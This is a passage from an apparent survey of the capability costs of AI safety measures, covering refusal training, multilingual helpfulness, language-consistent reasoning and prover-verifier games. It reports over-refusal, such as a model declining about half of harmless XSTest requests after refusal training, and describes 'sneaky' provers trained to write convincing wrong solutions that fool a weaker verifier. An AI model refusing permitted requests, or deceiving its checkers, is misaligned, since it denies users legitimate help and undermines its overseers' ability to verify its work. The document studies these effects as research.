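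Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, point to another cause. Training on fixed refusals gives every token equal weight, although the model mostly decides whether to comply within the first ten or so. Training on the later tokens may disturb the model's reasoning for little benefit. Fu and colleagues instead let the model write its own answers and corrected them token by token, using a copy of the model instructed to be safe. On five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, this gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than training on fixed answers, especially for the smallest.

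Models also seem to need very few examples to learn to refuse. Training s1.1-7B on ten DirectRefusal examples raised its safe answers from 38.3 to 89.3 per cent. But the model also went from declining none of the harmless requests in XSTest to declining about half. These requests only sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill (stop) a Python process.

### The cost in different languages

Reasoning benchmarks detect few false refusals or overcautious answers because mathematics problems don't sound dangerous. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured both problems in six languages. A poor answer in Thai may be due to safety training or to the model's weaker Thai, so they compared each developer's released model with a baseline version that had its refusals removed, testing both in the same language.

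As a baseline, Yoon and colleagues used models from which someone had erased a "refusal direction", a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests. Erasing it requires editing the weights but no new training, so the baseline should know as much Thai as the released model. They gave both versions 300 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests, in English and in translation, and had GPT-5-mini judge which answer was more helpful, showing it each pair in both orders. The baseline's win rate measures how much safety training reduced helpfulness, with 50 per cent meaning that the two versions were equally helpful.

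| Baseline's win rate (%) | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.5 | 28.4 | 50.1 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 33.6 | 34.0 | 44.1 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 37.6 | 40.0 | 51.9 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 36.9 | 41.4 | 54.7 | 44.1 |
| Korean | 37.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 43.8 |
| Thai | 38.6 | 40.9 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| Average gap to English (points) | +19.3 | +10.9 | +0.6 | −10.3 |

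Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training consistently reduces models' reasoning ability more in other languages than in English. Their results support this for Gemma and Qwen2.5, but there was almost no gap on average for Llama, and for Qwen3 the loss was larger in English.

Gemma's and Qwen2.5's win rates in the table are all below 50 per cent, which means that the judge usually preferred the released model in every language, though less often outside English. Part of the released model's advantage may come from damage to the baseline, since erasing the refusal direction lowered Gemma's average on a set of multilingual ability tests from 66.0 to 62.2. Yoon and colleagues checked that the damage was about as large in English as in the other languages, so the differences between languages are more trustworthy than the win rates themselves.

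When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of answers of similar length, the gap fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points for Gemma and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5. On ordinary requests that don't sound dangerous, Gemma's gap was 6.2 points and Qwen2.5's disappeared, so most of the effect appears tied to requests that trigger the model's caution. Outright refusals explained much of the gap on the hardest set of requests. On the other two sets, the two versions refused at similar rates, and the judge mostly preferred answers that were more practical or covered more ground, a difference that counting refusals would not have detected.

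As a proper ablation, they also trained Qwen3-8B-Base twice on the same 60,000 examples, adding 20,000 ordinary instructions the first time and 20,000 English safety examples the second. The model without safety data won 57.9 per cent of comparisons in English and an average of 41.6 per cent in four other languages, so safety training was again worse for English speakers. This agrees with the result for the released Qwen3 and suggests that erasing the refusal direction did not create the pattern. It can't confirm the opposite pattern in Gemma and Qwen2.5.

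Yoon and colleagues say Qwen3 loses little reasoning ability outside English because its safety training fails to take effect there. Their figures give this little support, because the released Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7 per cent of harmful prompts in English and 3.5 to 10.2 per cent in the other languages.

### Young's geometric account

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a theory of why safety training should cost anything. A language model represents a text internally as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another, so that moving the point in a direction gives the model more of that property. The tax rate is

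τ = ‖Pv‖²

where v is the safety direction, with length 1, and P projects it onto the subspace that the capability directions span. If safety is at right angles to every capability, τ is 0. If safety lies entirely within the capability subspace, τ is 1.

In a two-dimensional example, a single capability points east, (1, 0), and safety points mostly north but somewhat west, (−0.6, 0.8). The projection of safety onto the capability has length 0.6, so τ is 0.36. If training can move the model a distance of 1, moving it straight along the safety direction raises safety by 1 and lowers the capability by 0.6. Moving it due north raises safety by 0.8 and leaves the capability unchanged. In general, the largest safety gain possible without losing capability is √(1 − τ) times the distance. A developer who accepts a capability loss of 0.3 can get a safety gain of 0.94, but gaining the last 0.06 requires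 losing another 0.3 of capability.

Squaring the projection discards its sign. If safety pointed north-east, at (0.6, 0.8), τ would still be 0.36, but moving towards safety would improve the capability. The tax rate therefore measures how strongly the two are linked, not whether training will bring a loss or a gain. Young shows that the tax can be negative, but also writes that at τ = 1 any gain in safety requires a loss of capability, which is true only if the two directions are opposed.

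The theory also predicts how the tax rate changes as models grow. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so unrelated concepts share some of the space. Young divides the tax rate, τ, into a permanent part, τ₀, and a part that is roughly m′/d, where d is the number of dimensions and m′ is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only for lack of room. With 100 such capabilities, the second part is 0.1 in a model with 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in one with 10,000. The capability loss shrinks more slowly because it depends on the square root of τ. If τ₀ is zero, a move straight along the safety direction loses about 0.32 units of capability per unit of safety in the smaller model and 0.1 in the larger. If larger models gain new capabilities as fast as they gain dimensions, the second part doesn't shrink.

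The permanent part comes from tasks that really need the same skills. Young's example is persuasive writing, which, like manipulation, depends on understanding the reader. Young suggests identifying such capabilities by measuring each one's tax rate across models of different sizes and seeing where it stops falling.

Young reports no experiments, and the theory depends heavily on its assumption that safety and capabilities are linear directions in the model's internal space. Evidence supports this in simple cases such as refusal, but it is less plausible for finer distinctions, such as whether a chemistry question is homework or part of a plan to make a weapon. The theory also applies only to small changes, because a large one may rotate the directions themselves. DirectRefusal was not a small change, since it nearly halved s1.1-32B's score on MATH 500 in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

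Young attributes Huang and colleagues' results to an unusually large overlap between reasoning and safety. That can't be the whole explanation, because Xie and colleagues avoided most of the loss of reasoning ability on s1.1-7B by rewording the training data, which should not change the overlap in the starting model. The original training therefore lost more reasoning ability than the overlap required.

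### Null-space constrained policy optimisation

A method by Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, resembles the move due north in the example above. Niu and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They feed the model 1,000 general examples of common sense, mathematics and code, and record the inputs K that reach each block of weights. Safety training then proceeds by reinforcement learning, but before each update they remove the part that would change how the weights respond to those inputs. If Δ is the change to the weights W, they require ΔK = 0, so that

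(W + Δ)K = WK

and the model processes the general examples as before. In practice almost every direction gets some use, so they protect only those used more than a set amount, and the guarantee becomes approximate.

The method was tested on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On Qwen, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 13.8 to 0.5 per cent on HarmBench and from 41.9 to 19.5 per cent on SORRY-Bench, both safety benchmarks. None of its seven ability scores fell by more than 0.04 points. Llama became safer by similar proportions and lost at most 0.7 points on six of the ability tests, but 2.9 on AlpacaEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions. The paper's text gives the largest loss as 2.67 per cent, which does not match its table. Each training step took 5 to 8 per cent longer than without the restriction.

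Neither is a reasoning model, and both had already been through safety training, so the method had much less to correct than in s1.1-32B, which gave harmful answers 60 per cent of the time. Some trade-off also remained, since the models kept more of their general ability but became less safe when Niu and colleagues increased the number of protected examples from 500 to 2,000.

Even so, these results count against calling a measured tax unavoidable. Huang and colleagues wrote that the trade-off seemed unavoidable, at least when safety training comes after reasoning training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. But a comparison of a model before and after training shows only what one method lost. Niu and colleagues also trained Qwen with W-DOOR,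 an earlier method that reached almost the same level of safety:

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (%) | Successful attacks, HarmBench | Successful attacks, SORRY-Bench | MATH | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 13.8 | 41.9 | 74.8 | 81.7 |
| W-DOOR | 0.5 | 15.0 | 37.2 | 57.9 |
| Null-space method | 0.5 | 19.5 | 75.1 | 82.0 |

The null-space results are consistent with at most a small unavoidable loss of ability from gaining the last few points on SORRY-Bench, where W-DOOR was somewhat safer. The W-DOOR results alone might have suggested that making this model safe requires losing half its score on MATH.

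## Keeping a model's reasoning in one language

Checking how a model reached an answer requires reading its chain of thought, which is harder if the text keeps changing language. Developers can train or prompt a model to stay in one language. Estimates of how much this reduces capability range from almost nothing to half of the model's score on hard mathematics.

### Why models mix languages

When a developer rewards only correct final answers, the language of the reasoning makes no difference to the reward. DeepSeek trained its reasoning models with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), and most of the training studies below used it too. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

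advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem posed in Ukrainian. It reasons in Ukrainian four times and gets one right, and it reasons in English four times and gets three right. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the language. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages add up to −2 for the answers reasoned in Ukrainian and +2 for those reasoned in English, so training pushes the model towards reasoning in English.

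In *Cross-lingual Collapse*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on school mathematics problems translated into Ukrainian. At first, 98 per cent of the words in its reasoning were Ukrainian. Between roughly the 100th and 250th training steps, the model switched to English and its accuracy rose sharply. By the end of training, 0.3 per cent of the words were Ukrainian and accuracy had risen from 53.8 to 70.9 per cent.

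Models that are strong in two languages tend to mix them when they reason. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, gave several models the MATH 500 problems in Chinese. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was not trained with reinforcement learning on correct answers, changed language on 8.8 per cent of the problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same developer, did so on 77.4 per cent. The two models differ in other ways, so Li and colleagues call their conclusion that reinforcement learning causes the mixing preliminary. But they also examined a small model at several points during its reinforcement learning. It mixed languages more as training went on, and within a group of answers the mixed ones were right more often.

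Many of QwQ's language switches were short. For example, it wrote "undefined" in English in the middle of a Chinese sentence. The English word takes one token, while the Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. QwQ also used English for technical terms and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute". When the problems were in English, it switched to Chinese on only 0.6 per cent of them.

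### The language consistency reward

DeepSeek's remedy was a language consistency reward, equal to the fraction of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. The company added this directly to the rewards for a correct answer and for the right format.

Other researchers have tried different formulas. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, tested a small bonus, in which a correct answer earns 0.9 and the right language another 0.1. They also devised a strict reward that gives −1 to any response with a second language in it, however good the answer. *R3S* (2026) describes a reward that counts a correct answer only if the reasoning and the answer are both in the target language, with 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right language. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LANG*, leave out even that 0.1. For responses wholly in one language and in the right format,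 the rewards compare as follows:

| Reward | Right, target language | Wrong, target language | Right, English | Wrong, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek (leaving out format) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Small bonus | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, strict | 1 to 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| *R3S* | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fan and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

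With DeepSeek's formula, the one correct Ukrainian answer in the example above has an advantage of +2, the wrong English answer has −2, and the other six have 0. Training now favours Ukrainian, but the model no longer learns from the three correct English answers, which is one way the constraint can reduce capability. With the reward that Fan and colleagues use, the model would learn nothing from a group with no correct Ukrainian answer, since every answer would earn 0. They consider this a major obstacle in languages in which a model reasons poorly.

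Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences in reward. If all 16 answers to an easy problem are correct, a chain of thought with 2 per cent foreign words gets a reward only 0.02 lower than one with none. But the rewards differ for no other reason, so language alone determines which answers training encourages.

### DeepSeek's ablation

DeepSeek tested its reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to reason from examples written by a larger one. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the company's paper published in Nature in 2025, shows one training curve with the reward and one without, over about 5,000 steps. Language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward and stayed stable with it. The two versions did about equally well on AIME, but the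 one with the reward did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, though DeepSeek doesn't give a figure for the loss.

One pair of curves isn't enough to distinguish a small effect from random variation between training runs, and on a test as short as AIME, a loss of several points could go undetected. The consistency plot also runs only from 0.86 to 1.00, so most of the reasoning stayed in the target language even without the reward, which left the reward little language mixing to prevent.

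The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, nearly a hundred times as many as the small model. A model of that size might reason well enough in either language to lose nothing by keeping to one, or it might have learned more ways to benefit from mixing them. The ablation makes it unlikely that the reward seriously harms a model like the small one. It gives little indication of how much performance R1 lost, although DeepSeek kept the reward.

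R1 still switches languages. When Li and colleagues tested it on the Chinese problems, it changed language on 27.1 per cent of them, though only 0.38 per cent of its tokens were not in Chinese. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without the reward, changed language on fewer problems (10.9 per cent), but a larger share of its tokens were not in Chinese (0.82 per cent). Li and colleagues suspect that always choosing the model's most likely next token affected this comparison.

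### Imposing a language on a finished model

Li and colleagues tested whether QwQ-32B-Preview benefited from mixing languages by blocking it from producing English tokens while it worked on the Chinese MATH 500 problems. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems out of 500 (p = 0.0017). If the test was two-sided, that p-value implies a margin of error of about 3.5 points and about 80 changed answers, with about 54 going from right to wrong and 26 from wrong to right.

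That is a large effect for a small amount of English, since only 4.3 per cent of the tokens in QwQ's ordinary responses to these problems were not Chinese. Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking tokens may itself reduce performance. A model that has learned to recheck its work after writing "wait" may recheck less often when it can't write the word, whereas a model trained to reason in Chinese could learn a Chinese cue. As with other constraints imposed at run time, the measured effect is probably larger than the lasting loss of capability.

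The same constraint improved accuracy on fill-in questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese university entrance examination. Such questions probably appear mostly in Chinese in the training data, and QwQ was better at them in Chinese, but by default it still switched to English. Its default behaviour was therefore a poor baseline, since a developer who didn't have to apply the constraint could also have instructed it to stay in Chinese for these questions.

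Li and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict, from QwQ's internal activity, whether a particular language switch would help. They used it to block some switches and force others, which raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH 500 and 2.9 on the Gaokao questions. These gains are uncertain, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 points across five random splits of the data. If they are real, QwQ does slightly better with guided switching than on its own, so comparing single-language reasoning with ordinary QwQ slightly understates the accuracy lost by requiring one language.

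Simply comparing a model's accuracy when it happens to mix languages with its accuracy when it doesn't would be misleading. QwQ switched languages more often in longer chains of thought, which tended to come from harder problems, and it sometimes changed language completely after getting stuck. Its answers could therefore be wrong more often when it mixed languages, even if mixing helped.

A gentler method is to write the first sentence of the chain of thought for the model. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, began it with "By request, I will start thinking in", followed by the name of a language, all translated into that language. They tested 11 languages on AIME, GPQA and MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems. "Match" is the percentage of chains of thought in the requested language, first with an ordinary instruction and then with the added sentence:

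| Model | | AIME | GPQA | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | Match | 48.5 → 90.7 | 44.4 → 88.1 | 79.3 → 93.9 |
| | Accuracy | 17.4 → 8.3 | 25.5 → 19.2 | 50.5 → 48.9 |
| R1-Distill 32B | Match | 46.3 → 97.9 | 42.3 → 96.6 | 94.0 → 98.8 |
| | Accuracy | 25.5 → 17.0 | 40.3 → 33.4 | 70.2 → 71.7 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | Match | 32.9 → 95.8 | 32.8 → 94.7 | 83.1 → 98.6 |
| | Accuracy | 44.8 → 29.6 | 53.6 → 39.8 | 75.4 → 71.9 |

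The distilled 32B model lost a third of its AIME score but nothing on the easier MGSM problems. On MGSM it was already reasoning in the requested language 94 per cent of the time, so its unchanged score doesn't show that the constraint is harmless on easy problems. Skywork-OR1, which initially used the requested language less often, lost 3.5 points on the same problems.

Larger models seem to lose less of their accuracy. On AIME, the models with 14 billion parameters or fewer lost 44 to 52 per cent of their scores, and both 32B models lost about a third. Qi and colleagues also trained the distilled 7B model on 100 or 250 examples in each of Japanese, Thai and Telugu. The model then used those languages more reliably but was still less accurate.

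The AIME averages appear to cover every pairing of question language and reasoning language. If so, most of the pairings are ones few people would request, such as a French question with reasoning in Telugu. The loss of accuracy for a French speaker who wants to read reasoning in French could be quite different from the average.

### Training a model under the constraint

Zhang and colleagues report a much better result. They trained distilled R1 models on mathematics in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, using their strict language reward. For correct answers, they added a second reward of up to 1, based on how closely the intermediate results matched the model's own English solution to the same problem. The resulting model, M-Thinker, kept to the language of the question more than 99 per cent of the time in those five languages. Its 7B version was also more accurate than the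 original model. They conclude that the method "almost overcomes the trade-off" between consistency and accuracy. In the version of the paper published at ACL 2026, a language-processing conference, they add a 4B model and again report nearly 100 per cent consistency.

Zhang and colleagues also trained each model on the same problems with a reward for correct answers only, and this is the baseline that matters for the capability cost. Accuracy below, in per cent, counts correct answers in any language:

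| | Starting model | Correct answers only | M-Thinker, same data | M-Thinker, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, five trained languages | 34.8 | 50.0 | 35.6 | 42.7 |
| 7B, five trained languages | 58.6 | 65.9 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| 1.5B, English | 47.5 | 55.4 | 55.0 | 56.5 |
| 7B, English | 65.2 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 71.9 |

Trained on the same data, the constrained 7B model scored 8.8 points below the unconstrained one in the five languages. In an ablation of the 1.5B model, removing only the language reward raised the score by 14.6 points, from 35.6 to 50.2 per cent. M-Thinker improved in its second round of training, but Zhang and colleagues did not give the unconstrained model a second round, so it is unclear whether the gap narrowed.

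Their main measure makes this loss of capability easy to miss because it counts an answer as correct only if the whole response is in the language of the question. The unconstrained models switched to English, so they scored zero in all five languages. The measure suits a company that wants its product to reason in the user's language, but the score partly depends on whether models follow the constraint. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recommends measuring accuracy, the language of the reasoning and the language of the answer separately.

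Park and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on Ukrainian and Korean problems with and without DeepSeek's language reward. The reward kept the reasoning in the target language, but accuracy was 5 to 10 points lower than without it. (Elsewhere they put the loss at up to about 30 per cent of the gain from training. For Ukrainian that would be 5 points, so the two figures agree only at the low end.)

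The two studies mostly agree when their results are compared against the same baseline. In both, a model trained with a language reward was more accurate than the starting model, though the 7B M-Thinker needed a second round of training to improve on it. The rewarded models were also less accurate than models trained on the same problems without the reward. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the first comparison and Park and colleagues the second, which is the one that fits the definition of capability cost.

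Better training methods reduce the loss in accuracy. The 1.5B M-Thinker scored 35.6 per cent with the reward for matching its English solutions and 31.7 per cent without it, so the reward cut the loss from 18.3 points to 14.6. Fan and colleagues gave their models the start of a correct solution in the right language, written by a stronger model, and shortened this hint as training went on. On PolyMath, a mathematics test in 18 languages, their 7B model answered 15.6 per cent of the problems correctly and in the right language, compared with 13.9 per cent when trained with a simple reward for using the right language.

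Unconstrained training improved accuracy on PolyMath by a relative 9 per cent. If that is measured from the starting model's 13.5 per cent, the unconstrained model reached about 14.7 per cent, less than the model with hints. But the unconstrained model had no hints and might have done better still with them.

Fan and colleagues also trained a version of M-Thinker on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On their main measure, it scored slightly lower than the model trained with the plain language reward on both mathematics tests (24.4 against 26.3 per cent, and 12.0 against 13.9). M-Thinker's extra reward may not help every model.

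Outside mathematics, a model trained with a language reward can score higher than one trained without it. On MMLU-ProX, a broad test in many languages, Fan and colleagues' 7B model scored 35.9 per cent before training, 21.0 after unconstrained training on mathematics and 39.9 after training with the language reward. The unconstrained model had probably drifted so far towards English that it did badly on questions in other languages. A developer would have noticed this and changed the training, so the 19-point difference doesn't mean the constraint adds capability.

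### Four estimates for one model

Four of the research teams tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, including Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, who used the same kind of opening sentence as Qi and colleagues on general-knowledge questions in 15 languages. Differences in the model therefore can't explain why the estimates vary so much:

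| Study | Constraint | Languages | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reward in training | Not stated | AIME: about 0; LiveCodeBench: slight fall |
| Zhang and colleagues | Strict reward in training | Five, none of them English or Chinese | −8.8 on competition mathematics |
| Zhang and colleagues | Same model | English | −1.3 on the same problems |
| Qi and colleagues | Opening sentence | 11, including English | AIME: −9.1; GPQA: −6.3; MGSM: −1.6 |
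| Zhao and colleagues | Opening sentence | 15, including English | −2.9 on general knowledge (average) |

The language makes a large difference even within one study. On translations of the same problems, Zhang and colleagues' 7B model lost 8.8 points in the five languages and 1.3 in English. DeepSeek's small loss fits this pattern if its prompts were mainly in Chinese and English, like most of R1's training data.

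Difficulty matters too, because AIME problems need long reasoning and each step in a weaker language is another chance to make a mistake. Difficulty also affects how strongly models drift into another language when they are not constrained. Park and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics in Korean, and after 1,000 steps its reasoning was still 88 to 94 per cent Korean. When they added harder problems and trained for 2,000 steps, the figure fell to 14.5 per cent on school mathematics and 2.1 per cent on MATH 500. Part of that drop comes from the longer training, because the model still reasoned mostly in Korean after 1,000 steps on the harder mixture.

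Training under the constraint helps a model keep to one language without losing its initial accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tried three prompting methods on the distilled 7B model. These raised consistency in the five languages from 8 per cent to at most 25 per cent and lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 4.6 points. Strict training achieved 99 per cent consistency, and accuracy was 1.4 points below its initial level after one round and 3.2 points above it after two. But the developer gives up most of the improvement that unconstrained training would have brought. A prompting study can't detect that loss because it has no unconstrained training run for comparison.

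It may also be hard to add the constraint later. Park and colleagues found that once a model had switched to reasoning in English, further reinforcement learning could not restore reasoning in the target language. A developer who waits to decide might have to retrain from an earlier version of the model.

### English and less-resourced languages

Keeping the reasoning in English seems to reduce capability very little when requests are in English. QwQ almost always reasoned in English when the question was in English. The 1.5B and 7B M-Thinker models lost 0.4 and 1.3 points on English questions, and both losses could be due to chance.

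Qi and colleagues found that reasoning in English was consistently more accurate than reasoning in other languages, whatever the language of the question. If only the developer's staff or software need to read the reasoning, the developer can require English everywhere, often with no loss of accuracy. The Gaokao result is an exception, and there may be others where most of the relevant text is in another language. Requiring English also does little for users who want to check the reasoning but can't read English.

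How much capability a model loses by reasoning in a less common language depends on how much of that language it has learned. Park and colleagues compared two 1.5B models on school mathematics after similar training on Korean problems. The general-purpose Qwen model scored 42.2 per cent in Korean and 74.1 in English. HyperCLOVA-X, whose developer built it with Korean in mind, scored 63.2 per cent in Korean and 68.0 in English, and did equally well in both languages on the harder MATH 500. It also kept 98 per cent of its reasoning in Korean without a language reward. So a developer can avoid most of the loss by teaching the model the language properly, though this requires more data and training and may reduce the model's ability in English.

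The evidence for larger models is mixed. Zhao and colleagues compared an instruction to reason in the language of the question, which models often ignored, with an opening sentence in that language, which they mostly followed. Averaged over the 15 languages, the opening sentence lowered accuracy by 3 to 11 points in the five models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The two 32B models changed by −0.6 and +1.4 points, and a 70B model gained 2.7. Without the opening sentence, the 70B model had reasoned mainly in English about questions in most of these languages, so changing its reasoning language did no harm on average.

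Results for single languages are less reliable. The 70B model's accuracy in Arabic fell from 76 to 70 per cent, although the share of Arabic in its reasoning stayed at 83 per cent. Something other than the language caused the drop, perhaps the wording of the opening sentence or chance.

In Swahili and Yoruba, the three larger models all lost between 1 and 4 points with the opening sentence, but they were already much worse in these languages without it. When the 70B model was free to reason mainly in English, it scored 84 per cent in English, 63 in Swahili and 40 in Yoruba. With the opening sentence, it scored 86, 62 and 36. Most of the gap between English and Yoruba must come from something other than the reasoning language, such as difficulty in understanding the question, so it would be wrong to attribute that gap to the constraint.

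The 70B result doesn't show that large models can reason equally well in any language on hard problems, because general-knowledge questions need less reasoning than AIME, on which Qi and colleagues' 32B models lost a third of their scores. Fan and colleagues' hints improved the results of their largest model, which had 32 billion parameters, by 4.9 per cent over a plain language reward, compared with 41.1 per cent for an 8B Llama model. Bigger models may need less help to reason in other languages, but this comparison measures the benefit of the hints, not the cost of the constraint.

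Prompting can also fail on much larger models. When Qi and colleagues asked the full R1 to think in French, it nearly always thought in English.

Nearly all of these studies measure only accuracy, but the reasoning language can also change how many tokens an answer takes, and therefore its price and delay. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a study protocol on this question, argues for comparing quality and efficiency on the same problems, because a shorter chain of thought doesn't help if the answer is wrong. It also warns that experiments on a model's internal language pathways can't show how an assigned reasoning language affects accuracy, tokens, delay or energy use.

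## Making solutions checkable by a weaker judge

Reasoning written entirely in English can still be too long or muddled for anyone to check. A developer can train a model to write solutions that a less capable judge, such as a small model or a person in a hurry, can verify. The accuracy the model loses through this training is called the legibility tax. The first estimate for language models was about 20 percentage points on school mathematics. A later study reduced the loss to 0.1 points, but didn't test whether people found the solutions easier to check.

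### The prover-verifier game

Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games in 2021 for small neural networks and simple problems. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) adapted the idea to language models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to school mathematics problems with known answers, and a small model, the verifier, scores them. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

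Each round of the game has two phases:

1. The verifier studies correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover practises on other problems in two roles, which its prompt assigns at random. In the helpful role it earns rewards for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role it earns them for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.

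Both models then go back to their starting weights, and the next verifier trains on a mixture that includes the sneaky prover's latest solutions. The old tricks stop working, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third, its arithmetic was right, but it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made the father 75.

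The reward in the second phase depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution that scores below average gets −1 whether it is right or wrong. One that scores above average gets its margin above the average, positive if the solution suits the prover's role and negative if it doesn't. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions that score 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 1. If the solution scoring 1.5 is wrong, it gets −0.5, while a correct solution scoring 0.5 gets −1.

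The helpful prover can therefore earn a higher reward for a convincing wrong solution than for a correct but unconvincing one, and this incentive may itself reduce accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less well. They suspect that the two roles came to write in different styles, so the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the errors.

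### Completeness and soundness

A solution is checkable if the game achieves two properties. Let π(x) be the prover's solution to problem x. Let C be 1 if a solution's final answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and let v be 1 if the verifier accepts the solution and 0 if it rejects it. Kirchner and colleagues define the properties as follows:

- Completeness: C(x, π(x)) = v(x, π(x)) = 1 for every problem x. The prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solution.
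- Soundness: if C(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0, for every problem x and every prover π′ from the same family of models. No such prover can get a wrong solution accepted.

A verifier must accept true claims (completeness) as well as reject false ones (soundness), since one that rejects everything is sound but useless. Real models can only approximate these properties. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the standard definition from complexity theory, which allows for errors. The verifier must accept a true claim with probability at least 1 − ε_c and reject a false one with probability at least 1 − ε_s whatever the prover does, with ε_c + ε_s < 1.

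Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal version of their game has an equilibrium exactly when both properties hold. The proof assumes provers that can represent any function, and real training may not find the equilibrium, so they tested soundness by training new sneaky provers to attack the verifiers. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computation withstood three kinds of attack for 8,000 training steps in every round after the first. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of them for several more rounds.

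### The 20-point legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues also trained the same starting model with a reward for correct answers only. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives that model's accuracy as 80 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the model trained with the prover-verifier game. OpenAI reports that the game achieved half the improvement of correctness-only training. Together, these figures imply that the starting model scored about 40 per cent.

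Kirchner and colleagues then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. They collected about 16,000 judgements on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions.

| Model | Accuracy | How human judges fared |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | About 40% (implied) | Reliably told right from wrong |
| Trained for correctness only | About 80% | Slower, with nearly twice as many errors |
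| Helpful prover, final round | About 60% | As accurate as with the starting model |

The correctness-only model had begun to solve each problem in several ways, and later in training its solutions became largely unintelligible. Judges had the most trouble with its solutions to problems it could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

Judges also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. That result comes from a pilot study with ten judges, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it.

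Making up for a fall from 80 to 60 per cent takes a lot of extra computation, as the earlier example with the same two scores showed. But Kirchner and colleagues warn that they may have overstated the tax, because the solution the verifier read was also the prover's chain of thought, so the prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text.

Other features of the training may have lowered accuracy too. Half the prover's training was in the sneaky role, and both roles shared one set of weights, which may be why the helpful prover became less accurate towards the end of each round. Kirchner and colleagues also left most training settings at their defaults.

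The size of the verifier also matters. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. When it had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and the solutions were both inaccurate and hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues say better settings might have helped in both cases. Even so, the 20-point figure applies to one dataset and one kind of judge.

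### Separating the solver from the translator

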